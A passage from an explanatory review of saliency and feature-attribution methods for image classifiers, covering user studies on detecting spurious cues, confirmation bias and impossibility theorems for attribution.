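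In a side experiment, the researchers ran segmentation algorithms on images with the planted cues. The algorithms isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25 per cent of the examples, and they did not isolate the stripes or the blur effectively. If LIME's segmentation also failed to isolate the tag, LIME could not separate the tag's effect from that of its surroundings.

### Recommending a faulty model

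Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
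|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that no method worked without a warning and that only TCAV worked with one. That conclusion is strict for SmoothGrad, because its maps lowered the median rating for the spurious model from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4 or raised it. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the maps made people hesitate rather than reject the model. The warning did not change the SmoothGrad medians.

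Small differences in this table may also be noise. People who received a warning but no explanation rated the spurious model above the normal one, and nothing in the design accounts for this.

### When the image lacks the cue

Grad-CAM has the same problem with cues that are missing from the inspected image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch added to the training photographs. The model often classified sheep without the patch as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep. The map may have been faithful, but it could not mark a patch that wasn't in the image. The patch stood out under the study's own method, which examined the training images that most influenced the prediction.

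The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a different outcome for a classifier that learned to associate a white square in one corner with "automobile". Grad-CAM's peak fell on that corner in every image with the square and in 92 per cent of images without it. The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, but an inspector who had never heard of the square might well blame the map for highlighting an empty corner. The textbook also warns that such tools can catch a shortcut "only if you know to check".

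Combining maps from many images may help if some of those images contain the cue. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) did this with layer-wise relevance propagation, using test images that all had a watermark. The watermark became clearly visible in the combined results once about 15 per cent of the training images had one. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searches a network's activations for directions that may represent unknown spurious cues. Suppressing these directions substantially improved accuracy on the groups where it had been lowest in two standard datasets, which is better evidence of a spurious cue than a plausible map.

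### Predicting the model on new images

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how well people understood a model by asking them to predict its output. The study spread 1,150 participants over three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without maps. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps of what stands out in a picture, computed without the model, in case any heatmap made people pay more attention.

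The husky and wolf task recreated Ribeiro and colleagues' biased classifier. Another task used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The last used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the model had misclassified. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

| Task | No map | Map unrelated to the model | Grad-CAM |
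|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6 | 58.6 | 82.5 |
| Leaves | 75.2 | 76.7 | 82.6 |
| Foxes | 59.9 | 56.1 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM helped more than any of the other five methods on huskies and wolves. On leaves, its benefit was not statistically significant. Integrated Gradients did have a significant benefit on leaves, but averaged only 83.4 per cent. No method helped with the foxes. The study did not test LIME.

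Many of the participants evidently worked out the husky classifier's rule using only the images, the predictions and the maps. So people can find a cue that they don't know in advance. The conditions were favourable, because the background was visible in every photograph and the model got half of the examples wrong.

Colin and colleagues considered whether unfaithful maps could explain the failure on foxes. Deletion scores did not predict which methods helped people, and the relation was, if anything, slightly negative. This is weak evidence about faithfulness itself because deletion scores have known faults.

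The researchers prefer another explanation, that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Snow and grass look different, so a map that highlights the background is enough to suggest the rule. If the map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions looked, the less the maps helped. The explanation is convincing, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in how simple the model's rule was.

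A "striped wing" detector is more like the fox classifier than the husky classifier, so someone who sees only maps that mark the wing may not be able to predict how the detector will respond to a spotted wing.

### Studies of what people prefer

Many recent user studies don't ask people to find a fault. In *AIM* (2025), 107 participants compared Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary network with maps from a network trained to mask irrelevant regions. They chose the second network's maps in 70.7 per cent of 2,675 comparisons. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people which of four heatmaps, including one from Grad-CAM, was the "clearest and most accurate". They could judge clarity but had no way of knowing which map was accurate. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether gradient maps explained a decision sufficiently and made them trust it, but a high trust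 rating is a good result only if the model deserves that trust.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 participants heatmaps of images with at least two objects and asked which class the model was focusing on, a question with a correct answer. The question tests whether people can read a heatmap, as one of the first Grad-CAM studies did, but not whether they can tell a sound model from a faulty one.

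More accurate maps may not help if people misread them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence from user studies as mixed. In several of them, explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), a system seemed more predictable when people saw heatmaps than when they saw the same information in bar charts. The study could not establish whether this impression was helpful or misleading.

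### Seeing what one expects

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues say in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that explanations of single predictions are vulnerable to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that fit what one already believes. They cite other work for this claim and do not test it. There is little direct evidence on whether it holds for Grad-CAM or LIME.

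Confirmation bias could affect how people read a map that puts heat on both the wing and the trunk. A person who trusts the detector may see a wing with some spillover from a coarse grid, while a person who distrusts it may see a bark detector. *Mitigating Confirmation Bias through Hand-Drawing Videos* (2026), a study of charts, reports that ambiguity and time pressure both contribute to confirmation bias. It also cites evidence that people draw better conclusions from data if they first sketch what they expect to see. Similarly, an inspector could mark, before seeing a heatmap, where the heat should fall if the detector uses the wing and where it should fall if the detector uses the bark.

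People also skim. In *IKIWISI* (2025), people checked a grid of coloured cells that showed whether a model had detected each object. When a row was all one colour, they often checked only the first one or two cells, and some disregarded a lone cell of a different colour. The grid did not contain saliency maps, but people might skim a page of maps in the same way. If most of the maps showed heat on the wing, they might overlook the one with heat on the trunk, which could be the informative one.

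All these studies assume an honest detector, but a developer can also build a model whose maps mislead an inspector.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some attribution methods can't guarantee a correct conclusion, however skilled the reader. The reader in their proof sees only the attributions, one number per feature, and must decide how the model behaves when a feature changes within a chosen range. An example is deciding whether the output responds to small changes in a watermark's pixels.

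The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method divides up the difference between the output for the image and the average output for a baseline, such as a black image:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φⱼ is the attribution of feature j, f is the model, x is the image and X is drawn from the baseline. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, linearity requires each feature to get the attribution that its own function would give it alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features.

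A further assumption is that the features vary continuously, with some of the baseline lying outside the range the reader is asking about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the image with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this second condition.

Sensitivity is then the lowest probability, over all models that respond to the feature, that the reader correctly reports a response. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that don't respond, that the reader correctly reports none. The theorem states that

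sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A reader who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin also gets a total of 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues' one-variable network, whose output stays at 1 for every input above 1, shows why. Suppose a second network always outputs half its input. Both networks output 1 at an input of 2 and 0 at a baseline of 0, so any complete method gives the input an attribution of 1 in both. Yet changing the input slightly from 2 changes only the second network's output. The proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours the reader might want to distinguish.

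The theorem concerns the worst case, and the networks people train in practice might be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient. The sign of the attribution did not match the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time. In experiments with trained networks, Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case.

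### Whether the theorem covers Grad-CAM and LIME

LIME is neither complete nor linear in this sense, as Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example with ten striped patches, LIME's weights added up to only 0.016, although covering all ten patches lowered the score by 0.8. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to LIME, but LIME has a similar weakness. It can give identical weights to detectors that respond differently when one patch is covered.

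LIME also performed close to chance in the paper's image experiments. That version of LIME treated every pixel as a feature and used 100 noisy copies of each image. Even a small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so there were far fewer copies than weights to estimate. The result is therefore weak evidence about LIME with superpixels.

Grad-CAM isn't generally complete either. It is complete for a linear detector on average-pooled features, but there the step from the cells to the score is linear, so the theorem's assumption about rich models fails. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, but that isn't evidence that Grad-CAM is reliable.

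Other papers claim that some kinds of attribution are impossible when features are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. Merging LIME's ten striped patches into one also scores them as a group. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

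### Narrower questions and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues don't conclude that models are impossible to understand. A plain gradient correctly shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in one feature, which complete and linear methods can get wrong. Grad-CAM doesn't have this guarantee because it averages gradients over the grid.

For larger changes, one can change the feature and run the model again. If the output can change by at most L times the change in the feature, n random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a sensitivity of

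1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never report an effect that doesn't exist. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The cost rises steeply when several features change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the paper estimates roughly 20,000 trials for a sensitivity above 90 per cent. For a deep network, L may also be large or unknown.

Testing a specific suspicion takes far fewer queries. Someone who wants to know whether bark affects the "striped wing" score in ten photographs can replace the bark in each one and compare the scores before and after. This shows how that edit affects the score in those photographs, but only a person who had already thought of bark would try it.
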